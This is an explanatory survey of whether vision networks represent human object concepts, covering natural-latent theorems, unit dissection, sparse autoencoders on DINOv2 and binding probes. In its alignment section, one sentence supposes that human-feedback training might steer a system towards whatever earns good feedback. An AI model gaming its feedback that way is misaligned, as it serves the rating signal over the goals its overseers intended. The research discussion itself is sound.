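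The theorem concerns a network that converts images into slots and back. If both conversions are smooth and exact, and the network's own conversion back to pixels also lets each pixel depend on at most one slot, then each slot must correspond to exactly one real object. The order of the slots and the way each slot encodes its object remain arbitrary, so position and tilt may still be mixed together inside the sheet's slot, consistent with the impossibility theorem.

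The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a scene contains a sheet and a pen, each described by four numbers, and a network has two slots that hold four numbers each. Drawing half the sheet and half the pen would take eight numbers, so one slot could not hold all the information needed. Some of it would have to go into the other slot, and some pixels would then depend on both slots, which breaks the condition on the network. The argument doesn't assume anything about which things tend to appear together. This is an advantage because cups usually appear with tables, and a purely statistical definition might treat the two as one object.

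The theorem does not cover the sheet when it is seen through tinted glass, because each pixel then depends on both the sheet and the glass. It may still be possible to recover the sheet, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Brady and colleagues also list reflections and the borders where one object covers another as exceptions. Changing light is also a problem, because dimming a lamp affects every pixel on the desk at once. Real photographs therefore break the first assumption all the time, though often only slightly.

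The theorem also requires the network to represent a scene with exactly as many numbers as are needed to describe it. In practice nobody knows that figure, and slot-based models, which store each object in its own slot, usually have more numbers than they need. Brady and colleagues trained three existing architectures on pictures of two to four simple shapes, giving each slot 16 numbers when five would have been enough. Networks that came closer to meeting the theorem's conditions generally separated the objects better, but their slots also held some information about other objects, apparently using the spare capacity.

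A later theorem, in *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the rule about pixels. It allows different objects to affect the same pixel, provided that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. For a sheet under clear glass with a reflection, the pixel's value is s + r, where s is light from the sheet and r is light from the reflection. Changing r doesn't affect how the pixel responds to s. If the glass is instead tinted and lets through a fraction t of the light, the value is s × t, and changing t does affect that response. The theorem allows both kinds of interaction, up to a fixed level of complexity. A sheet that can also slide under the tinted glass interacts with it in more complex ways, and may exceed that level.

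These theorems define an object by how its parts vary together. They don't address how objects are sorted into kinds, so a network could represent the sheet perfectly in its own slot without classifying it as a different kind of object from a white tile.

### The forest simulation

Most vision networks have no slots, and their designers do not enforce the conditions of any such theorem. It is therefore unclear why these networks would represent things like sheets of paper at all. Quine's answer was that objects make experience easier to predict, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that good prediction does not guarantee that a model represents objects. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would predict everything that happens to the trees without marking which molecules made up a tree. Someone who wanted to count the trees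 would have to supply a rule for finding them, and that rule might be very complicated.

Trained networks often have a single unit, or a single direction in embedding space, that responds when a tree is present. Wentworth attributes this difference from the simulation to capacity. The simulation can pass along the position of every molecule, but a network has far fewer numbers to work with, so it does better to keep only what helps predict other things. Most details of a tree have little effect at a distance, because noise in the air between the tree and an observer masks them. "Tree" is a compact summary of the information that remains. Similarly, a camera across the room cannot register how the fibres in a sheet of paper lie, but the sheet's size, colour and position affect the image.

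Wentworth calls a concept of this kind a natural abstraction. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of what matters far away, and a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same ones.

The forest argument gives a good reason to expect networks to discard the fibres, but like Quine's, it leaves open whether they will form the concept of a sheet of paper or only that of a pale surface. Even where a network represents a human concept as a direction, the match tends to be approximate. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), networks in realistic settings seldom separate concepts as cleanly as simple theories predict, and the separation can improve or worsen during training.

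### Natural latents

To compare concepts across minds, Wentworth later worked out a precise version of the idea with David Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. They may explain the observations by different hidden variables, or latents. For instance, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* supposes that Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die while Bob uses a large neural network. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

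- Mediation: Λ accounts for everything the observations share, so that they are independent once Λ is known. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In practice this is approximate, and the error is H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after one observation.

The temperature of a gas is the standard example. It is the only thing two distant pockets of the gas have in common, and a thermometer in either one gives the temperature of both.

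For the sheet of paper, suppose that it is equally likely to be white or yellow. Two cameras photograph it from different angles, and each misreports the colour once in 100 times, independently of the other. Let Λ be the sheet's colour. Mediation holds exactly, because for a sheet of a given colour, one camera's report reveals nothing about the other's. Redundancy holds approximately. Before any photograph there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour, and after one photograph there is

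−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. If Alice can learn the colour from either photograph alone, then the photographs share that information, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about the redundant latent, given the mediating one, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.08, or about 0.16 bits, so any mediating latent Bob uses must determine the sheet's colour almost completely.

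The guarantee weakens quickly as the cameras become less accurate. If each camera records the wrong colour about 11% of the time, the limit reaches 1 bit, which equals the initial uncertainty, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that natural latents are the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could always choose either photograph as his latent, since each accounts for whatever it shares with the other. Alice's latent therefore has to be recoverable from either photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition.

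If Bob's latent can be a raw photograph, the theorem also holds for a Bob who merely stores pixels and has learned nothing about colour. It therefore shows only that his representation contains the information. A simple probe might be unable to read it, and Bob might never use it.

Wentworth and Lorell again appeal to limited capacity to argue that real systems should tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the observations share, so a predictor with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either observation alone, so a system that must not depend on any single input should tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions and have not proved them.

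### Where natural latents differ from ordinary concepts

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into observations, and their choice can change which latent is natural. Suppose a yellow lamp often lights the desk, so that both cameras record a white sheet as yellow on the same occasions. The sheet's apparent colour then explains all the agreement between the cameras, while its real colour does not, so the natural latent is the apparent colour, which Sellars's necktie seller had to learn to distinguish from the real one. If the observations came from different days under different lamps, the real colour would again be the better candidate.

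Something that only one camera can see, such as writing on the underside of the sheet, fails the redundancy condition and so isn't part of the natural latent, even though it may be almost all that a person reading the page cares about. There may also be no natural latent at all. For example, two single tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one toss is far too little to work out the bias. Using batches of many tosses solves this problem. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that 1,000 tosses of such a coin leave only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in a separate 1,000 tosses of the same coin.

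Batches also give a way to treat categories as natural latents. The colour of a sheet is common to different views of that sheet, but the concept of paper has to capture what different sheets have in common. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. For paper, the two observations could be two large piles of assorted sheets. Either pile would be enough to learn that paper is thin, folds easily and comes in certain sizes, and once those facts are known, the details of one pile are little help in predicting the other. This example assumes, however, that someone has already sorted the piles. Two piles of mixed sheets and tiles would also have general properties in common, so the definition alone does not pick out paper as the right category.

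### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. People state their goals in terms of ordinary things, such as "keep the documents dry", and a system can only act on such a goal if something in its model of the world corresponds to documents. Finding that correspondence is usually called the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the name slightly differently, for the problem of producing a system with a particular ontology. Its example is a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips, whose model must include paperclips for the goal to mean anything. The correspondence could also be lost later if the system revised its model and stopped treating paperclips as a real category.

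If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the problem is much easier, because the system will probably already have a variable close to the human concept. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth applied this reasoning to human values as well as trees. He gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple form. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would produce an aligned system, because the training might instead direct the system towards whatever produces good feedback. He put the chance of both steps working in the short term at about 10%.

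### The case for alien concepts

Researchers can accept every theorem about natural latents and still doubt the hypothesis. The theorems describe what follows when two reasoners make the same predictions about the same observations. The hypothesis is about which concepts real systems will form, so it needs evidence from real systems. That evidence is mixed so far. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on different data are converging on one shared model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far this holds, but that most results suggest some convergence between models trained for similar tasks.

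*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons why an advanced system might think in terms unlike ours. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and people's choice among them may reflect human needs and brains. A system built for difficult scientific prediction may find concepts that work better than ours. Or the structure of the world may be so strange that a system moves further from human concepts as its model of the world improves. The essay also notes that some concepts exist only because of a purpose, since nobody would sort pieces of wood into pawns and bishops without the game of chess.

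According to the essay, alien concepts are likely in physics and mathematics but unlikely for everyday things like chairs and trees. It argues that once a system can reliably pick out dogs, it may find no better way to predict what counts as a dog than the features people use. This is reasonable for a system whose task includes matching the human category. It applies much less to a network trained on pixels alone, because the penalty for its errors does not depend on what people would call a dog or a sheet of paper.

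### Achille and Soatto on trivial concepts

In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) make the bolder claim that standard networks cannot capture ordinary concepts at all. They argue that feed-forward networks, which process an input from first layer to last without looping back, can represent only "trivial" concepts. They identify a concept by its efflux, which is all the data in which it could appear. The efflux of a particular sheet of paper includes every image a camera could take of it, from any angle and in any light. They call a concept trivial if its efflux consists of a finite number of regions, each of which could shrink to a point without tearing.

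Achille and Soatto use "even number" as their example of a non-trivial concept. Consider a network that receives a single number and classifies it as even if the network's output is at least 0.5. If its units replace negative values with zero, a graph of its output is a line with a finite number of bends. After the last bend the line is straight, so it can cross 0.5 at most once more. Beyond that point the network classifies every number the same way, even though the numbers still alternate between even and odd. Achille and Soatto prove that networks using exponentials and other common operations fail in the same way. A network that can loop avoids this failure by counting down to zero and switching its answer at every step.

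The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. There are only finitely many digital images of a given size, about 10^473,000 for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels per colour. (Achille and Soatto give 10^150,000, which is close to the figure for greyscale.) Any way of sorting a finite set of images involves only finitely many regions, so a large enough feed-forward network could in principle sort all of them correctly. Achille and Soatto reply that no learner could ever see so many images, and that treating the number as infinite is more realistic. That is a good reason to doubt that a network will learn the right concept from a sample, but it does not show that the network is unable to represent it. The word "trivial" is also misleading, since it would cover a concept that occupied a billion separate regions.

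Achille and Soatto conclude that finite networks can encode physical objects, and they see learning as the harder problem. Photographs labelled "kitchen" might equally well illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", and photographs labelled "paper" are just as ambiguous. Achille and Soatto argue that a learner does better if it can control what it observes. It could turn a sheet of paper over, move the lamp or pull the sheet off the desk to produce images that distinguish between the possible meanings, whereas a network trained on a fixed collection is limited to the images it contains. Even a learner with this control cannot prove to an outside observer that it has the right concept, because the next image might always reveal a difference between its concept and the right one. They therefore think people should keep testing such a system for as long as they rely on it.

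## Features inside trained networks that match human categories

A network that could represent sheets of paper may still not do so after training. To find out what a trained network represents, researchers show it thousands of images, record how strongly some part of it responds to each one, and check whether the images that produce strong responses belong to a category that people use. They first looked at single units, each of which computes one of the numbers in a layer. Researchers call a unit a cat detector, for example, if its number is high when there is a cat in the picture and low otherwise.

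### Cats, beds and aeroplanes

The best-known early result comes from Google. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with about a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. The network was trained to reconstruct the frames while keeping few of its units active. They then tested its units on 37,000 pictures, about a third of which showed faces. The best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The best units for human bodies and cats reached roughly 77% and 75%.

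As a control, Le and colleagues removed the frames with faces and trained the network again. The best face unit then reached only 72.5% accuracy, so much of the original unit's accuracy came from the faces in the videos. After training, the researchers used labels to pick the best unit out of a large number, and even the one from the original network got nearly one picture in five wrong.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 scene categories, such as bedrooms and art galleries. No labels named objects. For each unit, the researchers collected the pictures that activated it most and asked online workers to describe what the pictures had in common. Many units in the later layers responded to objects such as beds and lamps. The researchers also cut away as much of each photograph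 as they could without changing the network's classification. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom pictures. The network learned to detect beds because this helped it recognise bedrooms. Training on office labels might produce a detector for paper in the same way.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers' descriptions with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where it was most active and compared them with the outlines:

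overlap score = area both active and inside the outlines / area either active or inside the outlines

If the outlines of sheets of paper cover 1,000 pixels, a unit is active on 800 pixels, and the two areas overlap on 400 pixels, the score is 400/1,400, or about 0.29. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples reach only about 0.30.

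The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because Bau and colleagues treated only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses as active. If paper covers 1% of all pixels, a unit that fires at random will score about 0.003, and a unit that fires only on paper can score at most 0.5. A score of 0.04 therefore shows a real but loose association. Freiesleben's other figures are a stronger objection. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the outlined concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

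Bau and colleagues found many object detectors in networks trained with labels for scenes or objects. The early self-supervised networks they examined had many units for textures but relatively few for objects. This is evidence against the idea that object detectors appear regardless of how a network is trained, although DINO and its successors are much better than those early networks.

The same group also found that changing such units can change what a network draws. Between 2018 and 2020, Bau and colleagues studied image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures. One had learned from photographs of churches, without labels for the objects in them. The researchers used a separate network, trained on outlines drawn by people, to find units whose activity coincided with trees in the generated pictures. Switching off 20 of these units removed more than half of the tree pixels and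 left the buildings in place. Switching on units for doors added a door to a wall, but usually not to the sky.

### Why single units were a poor place to look

Freiesleben argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when an instance of the concept is present, and removing or changing it affects what the network does with that concept. A high overlap score is evidence only for the first condition. He reports a follow-up study in which removing single units from an image classifier had little effect on its overall accuracy. Accuracy on the categories concerned fell by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

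If many units carry the same information, the others can make up for the loss of any one. The small effect of removing a single unit therefore does not justify Freiesleben's inference that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested the effect of removing groups of units from a network that classified scenes. When they removed the 20 units out of 512 in one layer that mattered most for ski resorts, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy across all scenes hardly changed. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. These results show that the network used information that the 20 units carried as a group.

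In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger networks, which have more units to spare, give each category a unit of its own. They used nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to one with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. People saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

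They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy varied little between networks. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Networks whose decisions were more like people's did not have clearer units either. The 80% figure overstates how clear the units are, because the two new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they chose less extreme pictures.

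A likely reason is that networks represent more features than they have units. Suppose two units have to carry three features, for paper, cups and pens. A network could give each feature its own combination of values:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Cup | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Pen | 0 | −1 |

The second unit has the same value for paper and for cups, so anyone who studied it alone would find that it responds to an odd mixture. But a linear probe can pick out paper by computing a sum such as 0.87 × first unit + 0.5 × second unit, which is about 1 for paper and −0.5 for the other two. If a sheet and a cup appear together, their values add up to (0, 1) and the sum drops to 0.5, so the scheme works well only if few features are present at once. Hundreds of units allow a vast number of combinations that barely interfere with one another. Researchers call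 this arrangement superposition.

Ordinary training does not discourage networks from spreading a concept across many units. Freiesleben cites experiments in which researchers trained units to respond less to particular categories, and accuracy sometimes improved. He concludes that networks can probably learn human concepts, since features learned for one task often help with another, but that they don't keep each concept in its own unit. He also expects them to learn concepts that people do not use. A network that separates sweaters from shoes may rely on a fine texture that is typical of sweaters in photographs and that people ignore because the shape is easier to see. A network might also recognise paper by a faint regularity in how cameras record smooth white surfaces.

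### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are spread over many units, researchers need a way to find the combinations without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out several versions. The basic procedure runs as follows:

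1. Freeze the vision network, run it on a large set of images and store the embeddings it produces. Call one of these embeddings x.
2. Multiply x by a table of weights W₁, add a list of constants b₁ and set negative results to zero. This gives a longer list z, with one number for every dictionary entry.
3. Keep only the k largest numbers in z and set the rest to zero. Other versions leave all the numbers in place but penalise their total during training.
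4. Multiply z by a second table W₂ and add constants b₂ to get a reconstruction x̂. Each column of W₂ is a dictionary entry, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the entries that are still active.
5. Adjust both tables and the constants to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the embedding and its reconstruction, and repeat over all the stored embeddings.
6. After training, look at the images that activate an entry most strongly and see whether they have something in common.

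The embedding of a patch in the middle of the sheet might be 2.1 × entry 407 + 0.8 × entry 9,112, plus a few smaller terms. Someone might find that entry 407 is active on white surfaces and entry 9,112 on things lying flat. The dictionary can contain far more entries than the embedding has numbers. The first five steps involve no human categories. This gives the method an advantage over a probe, which can only confirm a category someone already had in mind.

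The method assumes that embeddings are sums of a few separate features. It also favours features that save space in the dictionary, which may not be the ones the network uses. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, warn that the resulting features may differ from one run to the next, split one property between several entries, or mix several properties in one entry. They therefore treat each entry as a candidate feature.

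### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2, which had learned without labels or captions. Each embedding in the version they used has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder had to rebuild it from about eight entries. The researchers required every entry to be a mixture of embeddings that DINOv2 produces, to make the dictionary more stable across runs. The reconstructions captured more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings of ImageNet's pictures. Most entries drew on many units at once, which fits the explanation of why single units are hard to interpret.

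Fel and colleagues took linear probes for three tasks and calculated how much each entry contributes to the answers. An entry counts as important if it is often active and points in a direction that the probe gives weight to. When the task was to name the object in a picture, many of the important entries were active on objects or their parts. For many categories, however, one of the top few entries had no everyday name, and the researchers called it an "Elsewhere" concept.

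In a picture of a rabbit, such an entry is active on the grass and the sky but not on the rabbit. It becomes inactive when the researchers remove the rabbit, so it isn't a grass detector. They found the same pattern for foxes and cats. For paper, the equivalent entry would be active only when a sheet is in the picture, and then on the desk and the pen but not on the sheet. No ordinary word means "the part of this scene that is not the rabbit", but a network needs information about the rabbit to compute this feature. A map of where the entry is active would also wrongly suggest that the probe recognises rabbits by their background.

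Other entries are closer to what vision scientists describe than to everyday categories. For tracing the regions in a picture, the 50 most important entries were all active along outlines, such as the edges of animals' ears and of towers. These borders could help separate a sheet from a desk, but a border is not a signal that two patches belong to one object. For judging depth, Fel and colleagues altered pictures in controlled ways, such as by blurring away shadows, and found three main groups of entries, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and shading, and to changes between fine and coarse texture.

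Hundreds of entries were active only on registers, four extra embeddings in this version of DINOv2 that belong to no patch. These entries corresponded to properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Three other entries were active on nearly everything and indicated whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom.

DINOv2 has features that match familiar objects, along with many that do not. This is to be expected, because its training rewards any feature that helps match two crops of the same photograph, whether or not people have a word for what the feature detects.

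Fel and colleagues also doubt that a dictionary of separate directions is the right description. Self-attention forms weighted averages, and a block adds several of these together, so they suggest that an embedding may combine several positions, such as "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. On this view, the category "paper" would be a bounded region around some typical sheets rather than a single dictionary entry. This tentative idea is close to Buckner's account of a category as a region in a network's representational space.

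### A test against a human taxonomy

Examples of neat features do not show how common they are. Olson and colleagues counted them, using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into broader and narrower categories. ImageNet's 1,000 categories come from it, so a Pembroke corgi, for example, falls under corgi, which falls under dog. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on all 40 layers of a large version of DINOv2, using the embedding that summarises the whole image. They then checked whether the categories that activate a feature make up a complete branch of WordNet:

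coverage = number of categories that activate the feature / number of ImageNet categories in the narrowest WordNet branch that contains them all

Suppose a branch for paper goods held four ImageNet categories. A feature active for three of them would have a coverage of 0.75. If the feature were active for all four and also for white tiles, the narrowest branch containing all five categories might be man-made things, with perhaps 500 categories, and coverage would fall to 5/500, or 0.01. As Olson and colleagues acknowledge, a single stray category can therefore greatly lower the score of an otherwise sensible feature.

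| What they tested | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

Learned features matched a WordNet category about 80 times as often as random vectors did, so chance cannot account for the matches. None of the original units matched a category. There were eight times as many learned features as original units, but this does not explain the difference, because about 60 of the original units would have matched at the same rate.

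The matches are still rare, at about one learned feature in a thousand, partly because features in the earlier layers were seldom active. The scoring also accounts for part of the total of 479, because a feature that responds to just one ImageNet category automatically has a coverage of 1. A more informative figure is the 90 features in the thirty-sixth layer that responded to two or more categories and covered a branch completely. They included features for whales, for sharks and rays, for warships and for woodwind instruments.

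DINOv2 was trained without labels, so these groupings came from pictures. However, its training images already reflected collections that people had organised by category, and Olson and colleagues then trained the autoencoders on ImageNet itself. Whales may form a natural group in DINOv2 because they look alike, because their photographs all show sea, or because ImageNet's compilers collected several kinds of whale. The researchers' maps show that the whale feature responds mostly where the animals are, so it is less likely to be merely detecting sea in those pictures.

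The dictionary also loses some of the information in the original embeddings. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original embeddings and on the learned features. The features did slightly better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with 83.8% accuracy against 83.2%, but worse on paintings, cartoons and sculptures of the same objects, with 66.3% against 75.2%. Recognising an object across different styles of depiction is a large part of having the concept, and some of the information needed for this was evidently lost in the dictionary.

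### Broader and narrower features

People know that a narrower category implies a broader one, for example that every paper envelope is paper. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this relation among learned features, using six kinds of sparse autoencoder on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of a language model. They placed feature A above feature B if A was usually active whenever B was.

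Many of the resulting groups made sense. With a standard autoencoder on CLIP, about a third of the features belonged to a group. In one case, a feature for birds stood above features for kinds of bird, and a feature for chickens stood above others for roosters, hens and eggs. But angels also came under birds, probably because of their wings. Another group combined swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the captions CLIP was trained on, since the two look nothing alike but share an English word.

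Most hierarchies had only two levels, and the features did not behave consistently within them. In a sound hierarchy, strong evidence for an envelope should also be strong evidence for paper. Grandien and colleagues found that a strongly active narrow feature tended to weaken the broad one, and sometimes silenced it. The autoencoder can activate only a few features at once, so letting the envelope feature also carry the information that the object is paper leaves room for another feature.

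This failure may therefore be due more to the tool than to the vision networks. Similar problems appeared with all three networks, and they varied with the kind of autoencoder. One kind, which had a built-in hierarchy, activated its broad and narrow features together as intended, but the groups had little meaning. The evidence supports the modest claim that networks contain the material for some broad and narrow categories, but nobody has yet extracted a taxonomy that behaves as a person's would.

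### How interpretable the features are

Measuring whether a feature means anything to people is also harder than the early examples suggested. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several scores for this and adapted a test from work on language models. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model describe every square in words. A language model read the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activity in each square, and guessed what the feature stood for. It then used that guess to predict the feature's activity in new pictures. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 no relation.

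The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings well. On DINOv2, the "top k" version described above, the most common kind in the comparison that limits the number of active entries, scored between 0.06 and 0.16, while another kind scored between 0.35 and 0.43. The measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another. If two scores meant to measure the same thing rank autoencoders differently, a good result on one of them is weak evidence.

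The low scores may be partly due to the test, since short descriptions of small squares leave out a lot, and most of the guesses were rather generic. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the method's results with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62. They used only 14 pictures and two features, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Whether researchers find the concepts they look for

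One objection to all this work is that researchers find human concepts because they look for them. Among thousands of units, one will match faces or paper quite well by luck. When people look at the pictures that activate a feature, they notice what they have a word for and overlook a texture that the pictures also share. Freiesleben calls this confirmation bias and thinks it is worst with artificial images, which a computer adjusts until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. In one example, such images for a single unit looked like cat heads, car fronts or the bodies of bees, depending on the settings. When researchers use a dataset of outlined images, they can also match a unit only to concepts that somebody outlined.

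Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how much luck contributes to such matches. They matched dictionary entries from both trained and untrained autoencoders to properties that people had marked in photographs. Larger untrained autoencoders matched better because they had more entries to choose from. Trained autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones, so their matches were not all luck. However, some popular interpretability scores differed little between trained and untrained autoencoders, and a score for how well the original similarities are preserved was higher for the untrained one.

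Researchers can also meet the objection by finding the network's own groupings first and comparing them with human categories afterwards. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for regions of a network's space where the embeddings of many images lie close together. In a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, two clusters appeared around layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Around layer 140 they split into clusters for the final categories, with related categories still close together. The search did not specify these groups in advance, so the result does not come from looking for them, but the network had been given the category labels during training.

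Doimo also examined Image GPT, which had learned to generate images without labels. Its representations of images did not cluster by ImageNet category, but in its middle layers an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its category. An experimenter who trained a probe for dogs or for paper would probably have succeeded and could easily have wrongly concluded that the network grouped images mainly by such categories.

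The random controls and the predictions people made about new pictures show that the matches are not false. But the objection does show that a list of matching features, however long, is a poor guide to how many of a network's features match human categories. The counts in the WordNet test are more informative because they include the features that match nothing.

### From correlation to use

A dictionary entry, like a probe, may match paper only because it responds to desks, which often appear with paper. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change a single property of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene, such as umbrellas. They then checked the results by hand. An entry that encodes spotted breasts should switch on when the spots are added, and one that encodes umbrellas should switch off when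 the umbrellas are removed.

The matched entries in trained autoencoders generally responded to edits in the right direction, while those in untrained autoencoders hardly responded. For one kind of autoencoder on the bird photographs, increasing the dictionary size up to 2,048 entries kept improving the match with the marked properties, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries apparently contained entries that accompanied a property without encoding it. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They also found that small groups of entries matched a property better than any single entry did, and that linear probes matched better still. Their main results concern CLIP, which was trained on captions that already supplied human categories.

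Editing a picture can show that paper affects an entry. To show that the entry affects what the network does next, a researcher would have to remove it from DINOv2's own embeddings and look for changes in later layers. Fel and colleagues' ranking of entries does not show this, because it concerns probes trained on top of DINOv2.

Olson and colleagues changed learned features in an image generator, which altered the pictures in the intended direction. Those features were in the part of the generator that processes text, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from pixels. The church generator that Bau and colleagues studied provides better evidence. People had selected the church images used to train it but had given it no labels or captions, and removing its tree units made it produce fewer trees.

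## Whether a network groups the parts of one object together

A feature that responds to paper does not distinguish one sheet from another. Suppose two identical white sheets lie on a desk, one partly covering the other. Every patch of either sheet can activate the paper feature, and the corners can also activate a corner feature, but these features do not determine which corners belong to which sheet. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the problem of working out which parts belong to the same object the binding problem.

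The problem also arises for properties. The list "yellow, white, lined, blank" fits both a yellow lined sheet beside a white blank one and a yellow blank sheet beside a white lined one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information DINOv2 keeps about which properties belong together. Each picture contained 18 of the 64 possible combinations of eight colours and eight shapes, and probes had to identify which ones. The uncertainty before seeing a picture is 39.9 bits. The best probe on the whole-image embedding recovered 48.5% of this, although a similar probe identified the individual colours and shapes well. A probe that could use all the patch embeddings recovered 92.2%.

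The result for patches may be partly due to the shapes being small, since a small shape's colour and outline can fall within one patch or neighbouring patches. A sheet of paper may cover hundreds of patches, so the network has to relate patches that are far apart.

### Attention maps that outline objects

Recent work on this question grew out of a 2021 finding by Caron and colleagues that self-attention in DINO traced the outlines of objects, although nobody had given DINO any outlines. In self-attention, each embedding produces a query, a key and a value, three shorter lists of numbers. The network compares one embedding's query with every other embedding's key to decide how much weight to give each value. Each block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Caron and colleagues mapped the weight that the summary embedding's query gave to each patch in the last block, and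 the high weights traced the outlines.

According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), outlines taken from these maps scored 45.9% for overlap with outlines drawn by people, compared with 27.3% for a similar network trained on labels. However, *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) points out that the maps often include stray patches that belong to no object. The maps also show what stands out from the background, so even a perfect map of the desk could cover both sheets without separating them.

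### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested the separation directly. They took pairs of patches from photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and trained a probe to decide whether both patches came from the same object. For patches with embeddings x and y, the probe computes

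P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The term xᵀWy multiplies each number in x by each number in y, weights the products using a learned table W, and adds them up. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call this a quadratic probe.

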